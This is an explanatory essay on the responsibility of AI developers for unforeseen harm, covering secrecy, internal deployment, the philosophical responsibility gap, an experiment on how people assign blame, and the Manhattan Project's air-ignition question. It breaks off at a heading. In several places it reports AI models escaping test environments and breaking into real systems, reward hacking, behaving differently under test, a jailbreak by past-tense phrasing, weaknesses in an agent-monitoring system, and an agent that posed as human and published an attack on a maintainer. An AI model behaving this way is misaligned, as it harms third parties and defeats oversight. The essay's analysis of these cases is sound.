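# The responsibility of AI developers for unforeseen harm, and the ethics of building powerful AI in secret

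## What developers can foresee, and what they can keep secret

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that train artificial intelligence models. Those working at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Their responsibility for unforeseen harm concerns what they owe when a model does damage that nobody at the company intended or expected. Secrecy affects this responsibility because these companies use their strongest models internally before outsiders know what the models can do. When a company works in secret, fewer people are looking for dangers, and outsiders cannot prepare for those they haven't heard of.

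Scientists and lawyers faced the problems of unforeseen harm and secrecy in nuclear weapons and biology long before AI. With AI, the difficulty starts at an earlier stage, in how developers make the product.

### Why a model's design does not reveal its behaviour

When a conventional program goes wrong, somebody can usually find the faulty line in the instructions a programmer wrote. A modern AI model has no such lines, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths, called weights, whenever the model makes a mistake on its data. Developers then usually add a stage in which the model earns a numerical score, called a reward, for answers or actions that a grader rates well. The company chooses the data and the scoring rule,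 but the training process sets the billions or trillions of weights, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

The scoring rule tends to capture only part of what the developer wants. Predicting the next word of a text is a different skill from giving accurate help, though the two overlap. Models trained with rewards can also reach high scores in ways their makers did not want. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its models broke into another company's systems during a test, lists this "reward hacking" as a common problem in training and evaluation.

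Developers test their models, but a test covers only some of the situations in which a model will be used. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past a model's safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. In another experiment they describe, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Some models also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. For those models, more tests of the same sort may not help much.

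### Three kinds of consequence

A consequence is foreseen if the developer expected it and went ahead. It is foreseeable but not foreseen if the developer did not expect it, but a careful person in the same position would have expected harm of that kind. It is unforeseeable if even the careful person would have had no reason to expect it.

In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If a novice had succeeded, the harm would have been foreseen, even with the safeguards in place. The Hugging Face break-in looks more like harm that was foreseeable but not foreseen. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

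Clear cases of unforeseeable harm are harder to find, partly because developers now publish so many general warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* warns that misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions, can have outcomes "that developers may not have anticipated". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its analysis, the possibility that a model's capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. It is an open question whether such general warnings make every harm foreseeable.

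Whether a developer can foresee a harm depends on how broadly the harm is described. Any harm is foreseeable as "something bad happens", but none is foreseeable down to the exact flaw, server and date. A useful description is between these extremes, such as an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) getting out of a test and tampering with a stranger's machines. A developer can prepare for that by isolating the network and watching the logs, without knowing which flaw the agent will use.

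The boundary between foreseeable and unforeseeable harm also shifts as companies disclose incidents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Now that two companies have disclosed such incidents, a third would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen one.

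### Rare events in large numbers

Some arithmetic shows how an event can be unpredictable while its kind is close to certain. Suppose an agent oversteps its task once in every 1,000 runs; say it deletes files that nobody asked it to touch. Any single run then has a 0.999 chance of passing without incident. If the runs are independent, the chance that 5,000 in a row all pass is 0.999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times, which comes to about 0.7%. The chance of at least one overstep is

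1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993, or about 99.3%.

The developer should expect around five of the 5,000 runs to delete a file. Nobody can predict which runs or which files, but a developer who had calculated the expected number would not be surprised by a deletion.

A small test can easily miss the same failure. If the failure occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, a test of 200 runs will miss it about 82% of the time, and a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 37% of the time. Developers need roughly 3,000 runs to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

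Five thousand runs is not many by the industry's standards. Axios reported that Anthropic went through more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests in the review behind its July disclosure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluations of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that models in public use process every day. The paper also gives a general formula for the chance that an unwanted behaviour occurs at least once, which it calls the aggregate risk. If query number *i* has its own probability *pᵢ* of producing the behaviour, the aggregate risk is 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), or one minus the product of the chances of a safe answer.

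"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" presents a way to estimate the risk of rare failures before a model is released. The method estimates the probability of the bad behaviour for each test query, even when a single answer would look harmless. It then takes the ten riskiest queries, fits a line to how the risk grows as queries become rarer, and extends that line to numbers of queries far beyond the test. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is a wide margin, and the method assumes that the test queries resemble those of real use. It also requires someone to have named the behaviour in advance. Within those limits, though, a developer can no longer say that failures too rare to appear in testing are impossible to predict.

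The main weakness of the 5,000-run example is its assumption that failures are independent. Copies of one model share the same weights, so whatever causes one copy to fail may well cause the next to fail too. At the same average failure rate, this clustering makes a clean record somewhat more likely, but it also means that failures come in batches, which is arguably worse.

Looking for rare behaviour also costs money. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour on demand, so that developers can study it before deployment. None of the earlier training methods it covers beat the simple baseline of sampling the model until the behaviour appears, then training the original model on those examples. How much searching a careful developer should do therefore depends partly on the expense, and a frontier developer, with its computing power, can afford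 far more than an outside researcher can.

### Kinds of responsibility

Knowing that a harm was foreseeable is not enough to determine who is responsible for it, or in what sense. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that distinguishes several meanings of "responsible".

Causal responsibility means being a cause of the harm, though not necessarily the only or main one. Both a storm and an AI model can be causally responsible. Professional responsibility, which Porter and colleagues call "role-responsibility", means having the duties that come with a job. Those duties should be achievable and should not conflict. For example, a manager who holds an engineer to a delivery date cannot fairly expect the same engineer to hold the product back until it is safe. Moral responsibility means that others may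 demand reasons for what someone did, and may blame them if they fell short of a duty or of ordinary care. Legal responsibility means that someone can be punished or made to face a claim for compensation. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, while strict liability applies however careful the defendant was.

Those who contribute to a harm are not always held liable for it. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Investigators documented engineering failures at the company, each a plausible cause of the crash, but only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, was held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent but object to a pattern in which the nearest human takes the blame for a whole system. They argue that the machine cannot share the blame because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Some philosophers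 conclude that learning machines create a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which no person can fairly be blamed.

Much of that dispute depends on what the responsible person had to know. Porter and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible only if they were not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Read strictly, the ignorance condition would excuse a developer who never looked for possible harms. Hardly anyone wants that result, so the usual remedy is to appeal to culpable ignorance, which means not knowing something one had a duty to find out. When harm was foreseeable but not foreseen, the argument is then about whether the developer ran enough tests and whether anyone read the results.

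Blame depends on what someone did or failed to do, so a developer may deserve none for a harm it could not have foreseen. Once it finds out, however, it may still have a duty to stop the damage, warn others who run similar models, and check whether the same thing has happened elsewhere unnoticed. Keeping the incident secret would rule out at least the warning.

### What a developer can keep secret

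Talk of "secret AI" runs together several things that a company can hide:

- that a model exists;
- what it can do, including its results on tests of dangerous skills;
- how the company made it, which covers data, methods and computing power;
- its weights, which anyone with enough computing power could run as a working copy;
- the incidents it causes.

A company can disclose some things about a model and withhold others. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The company also published Model 2's score on a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. It scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5 (Zvi Mowshowitz,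 *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). The public therefore knew that the model existed and something of its ability, but had neither the weights nor any way to try it. OpenAI published a long account of the Hugging Face incident while keeping the model responsible for much of it inside the company. A developer can also do the opposite, and put a model's weights online for anyone to download while saying little about the data used to train it.

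Developers have different reasons for keeping different things secret, and a good reason for withholding one does not necessarily justify withholding another. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, and users can remove the safeguards, so safety is a reason to keep the weights secret. The reasons for withholding training details are mostly commercial. Bengio and colleagues grant that companies have legitimate grounds for withholding information about training data, such as intellectual property and security, but observe that withholding it can also conceal the use of copyrighted material. None of these reasons justifies hiding an incident from the people it hurt.

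Secrecy also has degrees, since a company can tell a regulator what it does not tell the public. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose high-level summaries for general readers and fuller details for regulators and trusted auditors. They take seriously the risks that a competitor could learn of a new training run, that rivals might speed up in response, and that a description of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get round them. They also give an example of the benefit of outside access. David Rein, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company's own staff had not found. Those weaknesses were foreseeable, in the sense that a competent person who looked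 could find them.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model inside its own organisation, whether or not it releases the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to systems available only to the company that built them. Charnock and colleagues object that this excludes models that customers can also use but that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or generating data for the next model. The wider definition fits current practice better. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic stated that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and data generation, at a time when a limited set of customers also had access. An internal-only model, by contrast, is one that the company does not offer to the public at all.

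Developers were keeping models in-house before the practice became a subject of debate. Stix and colleagues point out that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. They see two main incentives to keep a model internal for longer, or permanently. First, it can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. Second, a company that expects whichever firm reaches human-level AI first to take the whole market has reason not to give rivals its best tool.

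A model may also run under quite different conditions inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the likely differences. Customers get a version trained to refuse harmful requests, with filters and logged access. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and may let it read the company's code, change experimental code or start training runs. Stix and colleagues conceded in 2025 that their own account of such differences was speculative because companies published so little, and the details surely vary between firms. Whatever the details, a model with access to the systems that train its successors can do damage that would be impossible for a chatbot in a browser window.

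A company can also use a model internally without outsiders seeing it. When a company sells a model, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Internal use produces none of those signals, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. They contrast this with nuclear plants in the United States, where government inspectors work on site. They also argue that internal use precedes everything the public later sees, so if a company's best model helps design the next one, private choices shape the products that follow and how soon they arrive.

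### Four questions for every case

Four questions apply to any dangerous project of this sort, whether its builders are working on a bomb, a virus or a model.

1. What could have been foreseen? The answer concerns the kind of harm, and what a careful person with the builders' knowledge would have gone looking for.
2. Who was allowed to know? Colleagues, a regulator, the government and the public may each have had a different part of the story, or none of it.
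3. Who bore the risk? With AI it is often someone who had no say. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure: where the harm falls on third parties, a company has too little reason to spend money on preventing it.
4. What happened when something went wrong? This covers who noticed, how quickly they told the people affected, whether the work stopped, and who paid.

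## The argument that no one is responsible for what a learning machine does

When a machine hurts somebody, people usually blame its user or its maker. The philosopher Andreas Matthias illustrates this rule with a candle. If someone uses a candle in the ordinary way and burns the house down, the user is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The user is in control of a candle, or of a machine with a manual, because they understand what it will do. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that the rule doesn't apply to learning machines because neither the maker nor the user knows what such a machine will do next.

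John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, called the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (The Irish Times, 2023). It has since become the usual starting point for disputes about who is responsible for AI.

### The argument, premise by premise

Matthias's reasoning comes down to four premises, the last of which he mostly takes for granted.

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control, in the sense that they could freely choose between alternatives.
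2. The maker of a learning machine can neither predict nor control its particular actions.
3. The user cannot do so either.
4. The machine itself cannot bear the blame.

If all four are true, some harms have no one to blame for them.

Most of the paper defends the second premise. In one example, a lift system in an office tower learns traffic patterns by trial and error, and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer's learning program was sound, but the lift had since changed its own settings to suit the building. The manufacturer also could not have removed the errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child.

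To support the third premise, Matthias describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose. In other cases the machine works too fast for anyone to supervise it.

Matthias thought it unrealistic for society to give these machines up. He wanted morality and law to find some way of dealing with the gap. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposed criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense. By 2023 he had turned his attention to the machines' owners, and he told The Irish Times that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

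His examples fit today's AI models imperfectly. The lift keeps learning while people ride in it, whereas developers normally fix a language model's weights before deploying it, so they can test the same model they will run. That makes the second premise harder to defend, but not indefensible, because an AI agent can change in use even when its weights do not. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues point out in *No One to Blame* (2026) that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, can rewrite one of the files that shape its behaviour.

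### Sparrow's weapon and the missing defendant

Matthias left out the argument for the fourth premise, and Sparrow (2007) supplied it in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face that charge when the aircraft does it.

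He does not hold the programmers responsible unless they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. And a weapon that learns from experience will make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but thinks it becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets. The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and that the suffering must be real enough that we would owe the machine redress if it turned out to be innocent. He sees no prospect of a machine that could suffer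 in this way in the foreseeable future.

Sparrow places autonomous weapons in the same position as child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, yet do not understand enough to deserve punishment. He also holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so he concludes that deploying autonomous weapons is wrong.

Matthias and Sparrow start from similar premises but recommend opposite things. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines, while Sparrow thinks an army can and should do without autonomous weapons. An AI company deciding whether to run a new model is closer to Sparrow's army, because it can wait or run the model with fewer permissions.

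Sparrow's argument is most open to attack where it moves from saying that a machine is unpredictable to saying that it really chooses. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (Robillard 2017) argues that it is incoherent to say a machine makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. On this view, the machine is responsible if its decisions are genuine, and otherwise the decisions belong to the people behind it. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is a fair reply, since children do seem to make real choices without being fully responsible for them. But nobody has shown that current AI models make choices in the sense that children do. Unless someone does, Sparrow's own artillery comparison implies that the people who launched the system are responsible.

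### Many hands

Responsibility can also be unclear when the machine doesn't learn. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing. The best known is "many hands", where so many people contribute to a product that none of them seems answerable for it. The others are treating bugs as nobody's fault, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits her account for machine learning.

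In an AI company, one team may collect the data, another design the rewards and a third run the safety tests, while an executive sets the release date. Each knows something relevant, so the company may have all the knowledge that Matthias's first premise requires even if no single employee does. This problem is different from that of an unpredictable machine and easier to solve, because the company can assign a named person to combine what they each know.

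AI agents can increase the number of parties involved in a harm, and some of those parties may be human. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers agents that hire people through online labour platforms. On one such platform, RentAHuman, an agent advertised for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to its user outside a club in Barcelona. Krook worries that an agent could divide a crime into errands that look just as harmless. The people running the errands would have no criminal intent, the agent cannot have criminal intent under the law, and the user may have asked only for something legal.

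### What the maker did know

Those who deny the responsibility gap mostly dispute the second premise. They argue that the maker may not have known what the machine would do on a given day, but knew it was unpredictable and ran it anyway.

Matthias anticipates this objection in two footnotes. In one he grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative. In the other he rejects the reply that makers can predict errors statistically, on the grounds that a statistic is no guarantee against error.

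Neither footnote is sufficient. A statistic cannot show who is to blame for a particular error, but developers are usually criticised for deciding to accept a known rate of errors. In the earlier example of 5,000 runs, a developer who expects about five deletions and starts without making backups has decided to let other people lose files. A developer who argues that there was no safe alternative is trying to justify taking a risk, and so admits that it knew of the risk and cannot also say "I could not have known".

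Some harms can be foreseen from the data before anyone switches the system on. *Responsibility and automated decision making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), discusses lending and notes that software built on biased human decisions can show the same bias. A developer who trained a lending program on records of such decisions could foresee that it might treat some applicants unfairly, even without knowing which ones.

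A developer may fail to foresee a harm because it never looked for it. Holly Smith's paper "Culpable Ignorance" (1983) is the standard treatment of this kind of ignorance. Smith separates two acts. In the first, which she calls the benighting act, a person fails to learn something they should have learned. In the second, they do harm because they don't know it. In one of her cases, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes because he hasn't read the journal that would have warned him. He means well when he treats the baby, so if he is to blame, it must be for not reading the journal.

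Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "tracing." A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash, so we trace the blame back to the decision to drink before driving. For an AI developer, the earlier decision might be to skip a test or to leave a test machine connected to the internet.

However, tracing works only if the person could have expected harm of roughly that kind at the earlier moment. It can also lead to a regress. If the developer sincerely believed the test was unnecessary, we have to ask whether they were culpable for that belief, then whether they were culpable for what led to it, and so on. The regress probably ends soon for frontier developers, because they publish warnings about the behaviour in question, but a student who fine-tunes a small model at home has a better excuse.

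Johannes Himmelreich, in "Responsibility for Killer Robots" (2019), instead disputes the gap argument's assumption that a commander has no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He suggests more generally that people can be responsible because they are in command. Human soldiers also make their own decisions, and armies do not excuse officers for that reason. A developer similarly decides what its agent may access and when to stop it. But the developer can only stop what it notices, and Matthias had already observed that a maker may learn of an agent's fault much too late to intervene.

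Daniel Tigard's "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) argues more broadly that responsibility is a flexible practice with several forms, so we can still ask someone for their reasons where blame is out of place. This seems right but incomplete. A developer that cannot trace why its model acted as it did can give reasons only for running the model, and an injured person may want more than an explanation.

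All these sceptics leave open how much blame a developer deserves. Smith had already raised this question about her doctor, asking whether he is to blame for the child's injury or only for not reading the journal. Suppose two laboratories skip the same test, and one's model causes no harm while the other's wrecks a hospital's records. If the laboratories are to blame only for skipping the test, they deserve equal blame, which may be quite small compared with the damage.

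### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Susan Wolf considered a similar pair in "The Moral of Moral Luck" (2001). Two lorry drivers are equally careless, and a child runs in front of only one of them. Wolf thinks they are equally at fault, but she argues that something would be wrong with the unlucky driver if he felt no worse than the lucky one. He would lack a readiness to accept the consequences of his actions beyond his strict share of the fault, a virtue that Wolf calls nameless and likens to generosity.

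Trystan Goetze applied a related idea to computing in 2022. According to *When AI Moves Downstream*, by Grodzinsky, Miller and the computer scientist Marty Wolf, Goetze likens developers' relationship with their software to that of parents with their children or citizens with their country. A parent can feel ashamed of what a child has done, and answer for it, without being to blame. Goetze calls this relationship moral entanglement, and the responsibility that comes with it vicarious responsibility.

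Grodzinsky and colleagues accept that the idea fits some cases but worry that it lets developers off too lightly. Someone who writes software for hijacking heart pacemakers, for example, is directly to blame when a murderer uses it. They also insist that developers have a duty to anticipate problems before release, and that those who neglect this duty are more than vicariously responsible. To illustrate the danger, they cite a 2023 post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Altman attributed the bug to an open-source library and wrote "we feel awful about this", which they take to mean that he felt bad but not responsible.

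In "Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?" (2022), Maximilian Kiener compares taking responsibility to giving consent, an act that by itself changes what people owe each other. He rejects the idea that a commander could accept blame and punishment in advance. But he argues that a person can take on answerability, the obligation to account for the harm to those affected, either before or after it happens.

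The difficulty with both proposals is that someone has to step forward. Goetze can say that developers ought to, but Kiener's power to take responsibility has no effect until someone uses it, and a company could use it selectively. A company that conceals an incident has plainly not made itself answerable to the victims, whatever its staff feel in private. It is also not obvious who in a company of several thousand people should feel entangled. The chief executive may know little about the decision, and the engineer who made it may have moved to a competitor.

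### More than one gap

Perhaps the dispute has lasted because people are arguing about different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the gap into four:

- a gap in culpability, where no one fairly deserves blame, which is roughly Matthias's worry;
- a gap in moral accountability, where the people involved cannot explain to others what they did and why;
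- a gap in public accountability, where officials or institutions cannot give the public such an explanation;
- a gap in active responsibility, where those who build or use the system do not recognise, or cannot carry out, their duty to prevent harm.

Responsibility gaps can have technical, organisational or legal causes, and they can appear with machines that do not learn. Distinguishing culpability from accountability explains how Tigard and Matthias can both be partly right, since a developer may have a full excuse against blame and still owe an explanation. Hiding a model makes public accountability nearly impossible, because nobody outside knows what to ask, but it does not make the builders less culpable.

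Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is to design the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that the system responds to the reasons of the people who should be in charge. This is a sensible aim for future systems, but it offers less to someone already injured by a system that wasn't designed that way. It also gives a company no way to decide which responsibility gap to close first when closing one would widen another. For instance, if a person must sign off on every decision, there will be someone to blame, but that person may have no real power to intervene.

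### Harm of a kind no one could have expected

The hardest case for everyone is a new kind of harm that a careful developer had no reason to expect, even after searching for dangers. On Smith's approach, the developer's ignorance is not culpable, because the developer didn't neglect any available information that would have revealed the danger. Tracing the harm back leads to an earlier decision, but the developer made that decision without any hint of this danger.

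Knowing in general that a model could do surprising things is not enough to make its developer blameworthy for the harm that results. Everyone who has introduced a new drug or material knew that surprises happen, and if that were sufficient for blame, no amount of care would make any difference. This general knowledge does create duties to keep searching for surprises, to watch the system while it runs, and to limit how much damage a surprise can do. A developer who neglects these duties deserves blame for neglecting them. When a developer has fulfilled them all and harm still occurs, there seems to be a real gap in culpability, though probably a much narrower one than Matthias described.

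The proposals by Wolf, Goetze and Kiener are most useful here because they do not depend on fault. None of them settles who pays for the harm, but the law can decide that without finding anyone to blame.

A developer working in secret will find it harder to argue that no one could have expected the harm. That argument depends on what competent people would have foreseen, and a company that let few of them examine the system has weak evidence for it.

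### How ordinary people assign blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments to measure whom people blame. Participants in Britain and the United States read a story about the hacking of hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. The hacker was an AI system in all but the third experiment. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the outcome.

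In the first experiment, 50 people considered a case in which a user asks the AI only to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides to hack the bank. On average, they gave the AI 78 for blame and the user 45. The researchers' effect size for this difference was *d* = 0.66, or about 0.66 standard deviations (by convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large). For causing the loss, the average scores were 80 for the AI and 42 for the user (*d* = 0.78).

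The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user more than the AI, 87 against 47 (*d* = 0.96). When the AI chose the method, they again blamed the AI more than the user, 74 against 50 (*d* = 0.48). Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. A third experiment, with 160 people, reversed the roles. Participants gave a blame score of 94 to a human who decided to rob the bank after a vague instruction from an AI, and 74 to an AI that did the same thing (*d* = 0.94).

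Carro and Lagnado introduced the developer in their fourth experiment and kept 159 participants for the analysis. In one story, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had not tested the AI adequately, and experts said that adequate tests could have revealed the problem in advance.

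| Average rating (0–100) | Developer ignored test results | Developer skipped adequate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: cause | 77.9 | 81.8 |
| Developer: blame | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Developer: foreseeability | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| User: blame | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| AI: blame | 49.2 | 68.5 |

Participants thought the developer that skipped the tests was much less able to foresee the harm (*d* = 0.70), but blamed it about as much. The small difference in blame was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.15, *p* = 0.29). This is consistent with the intuition behind culpable ignorance, that failing to check for harm is no excuse.

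The comparison is imperfect because the user was a criminal in the first story, while in the second he made an innocent request and went grocery shopping. Participants may have blamed the developer less in the first story because they could blame the criminal. The researchers also chose sample sizes to detect differences of about half a standard deviation, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

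When the story in which the AI chose the method also included the developer, the user's blame score fell from 50 to 36, but the AI's did not fall significantly. The fifth experiment, with 160 people, described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. The innocent user's blame score then fell from 50 to 28, although his conduct had not changed. This looks like the problem of many hands, with software components in place of people, and a company's lawyers could use it by describing a product as a long list of parts.

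Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the responsibility gap. The results show that people still blame a machine's maker when the machine is autonomous. But in both stories the developer had done something wrong, and Matthias's argument concerns a maker who has not. An experiment with a careful developer and an unexpected harm would be a better test.

### Why practitioners find no one to hold to account

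Nguyen and colleagues began with 15 academic papers on unaccountability, then reanalysed 27 interviews with people who work with AI from a wider project on AI accountability. Thirteen interviewees had technical backgrounds, seven legal and seven sociotechnical. The researchers used both sources to derive 20 conditions under which accountability fails, in nine categories.

Several interviewees made arguments close to the philosophers'. One engineer said that with probabilistic systems "it is difficult to point the finger at someone". A researcher asked whether a developer is still accountable for a model that has spent six months learning on its own in use, a case like Matthias's lift. Another engineer thought AI developers might copy Boeing and blame a supplier for a failed component.

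Other explanations had little to do with how the technology works. The interviews contained 20 passages about practitioners who had no contact with the accountability standards meant to guide them, a problem that appeared in none of the 15 papers. Passages about companies that excuse themselves by presenting AI as inevitable or too complex to govern were much more common in the papers (27) than in the interviews (4). These counts do not measure how common a problem is, and the original interviewers had not designed their questions for this purpose. Still, an engineer's unfamiliarity with a standard is easier to fix than the opacity of a neural network.

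Nguyen and colleagues claim that some arrangements make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", which is stronger than this evidence supports. They themselves say that clear allocation of responsibility can deal with the many-hands problem inside a company, and that new rules or incentives could in principle deal with most of the other conditions. No effort can make an AI system feel punishment or remorse. That supports Matthias's fourth premise, but it doesn't show that the humans can't be held accountable.

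Their test case was OpenClaw, where they found 17 of the 20 conditions. In early 2026 an OpenClaw agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent had presented itself as a human coding specialist. The person running it could have prevented the attack, but for more than a week nobody could identify that person.

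## The atomic bomb: a danger calculated in secret

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the best-known case of scientists judging in secret how dangerous their own work was. In 1942 its physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion could set the air on fire, and correctly concluded that it could not. In 1954 American bomb designers predicted the force of a hydrogen bomb and were wrong by a factor of two and a half. Both groups were experts working in secret, so secrecy alone does not explain why only one was right.

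### Could the air catch fire?

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, met a few theoretical physicists in Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight of those present, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller was already interested in using an explosion from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, to start fusion, the joining of light ones. He asked whether the heat of a fission bomb might also fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

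Bethe later told the story to the journalist John Horgan, whose transcript appears in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, in person. Meanwhile Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Philip Ball, in Nautilus, dates Oppenheimer's trip to July 1943, but Bethe's date of 1942 fits better with the Berkeley meeting.

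Teller later had Konopinski study the question in more detail. The best-known version of the analysis is the report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, so it may not match what the physicists had worked out beforehand.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. The gain for each nitrogen nucleus is

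gain = ½ *n* ⟨*σv*⟩ *Q*

Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, *σ* is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, *v* is their relative speed, and *Q* is the energy from one fusion. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds in the hot gas, and the factor of one half avoids counting each pair twice. The energy loss comes mainly from electrons, which give off light when charged particles deflect them. Air is so transparent that most of this light escapes.

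Nobody had measured *σ* for nitrogen, so the three physicists deliberately chose values that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision would cause fusion, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that seemed plausible. According to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a step-by-step explanation of the report, they found that the losses were thousands of times greater than the gains at lower temperatures. The ratio fell as the air got hotter, but never below 1.6.

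The danger was smaller than a margin of 1.6 suggests. That margin applies at a temperature of about 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, whereas Bethe (1946) estimated that the air around a real bomb would reach about one million. Later measurements suggest that the true target area, *σ*, is less than half the assumed value. Since the gain is proportional to *σ*, that correction alone would raise the margin above 3. The bomb would also have to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius, because in a smaller one the fast particles would escape before passing on their energy. The first bomb fell short of that by a factor of about 100 million.

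The report nevertheless ended by noting a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. It called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. In October 1945 Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions depended on longer extrapolations. Teller was defending the hydrogen bomb at the time, which gave him a reason to make the earlier uncertainty look larger by comparison.

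### Who checked, and the "three in a million"

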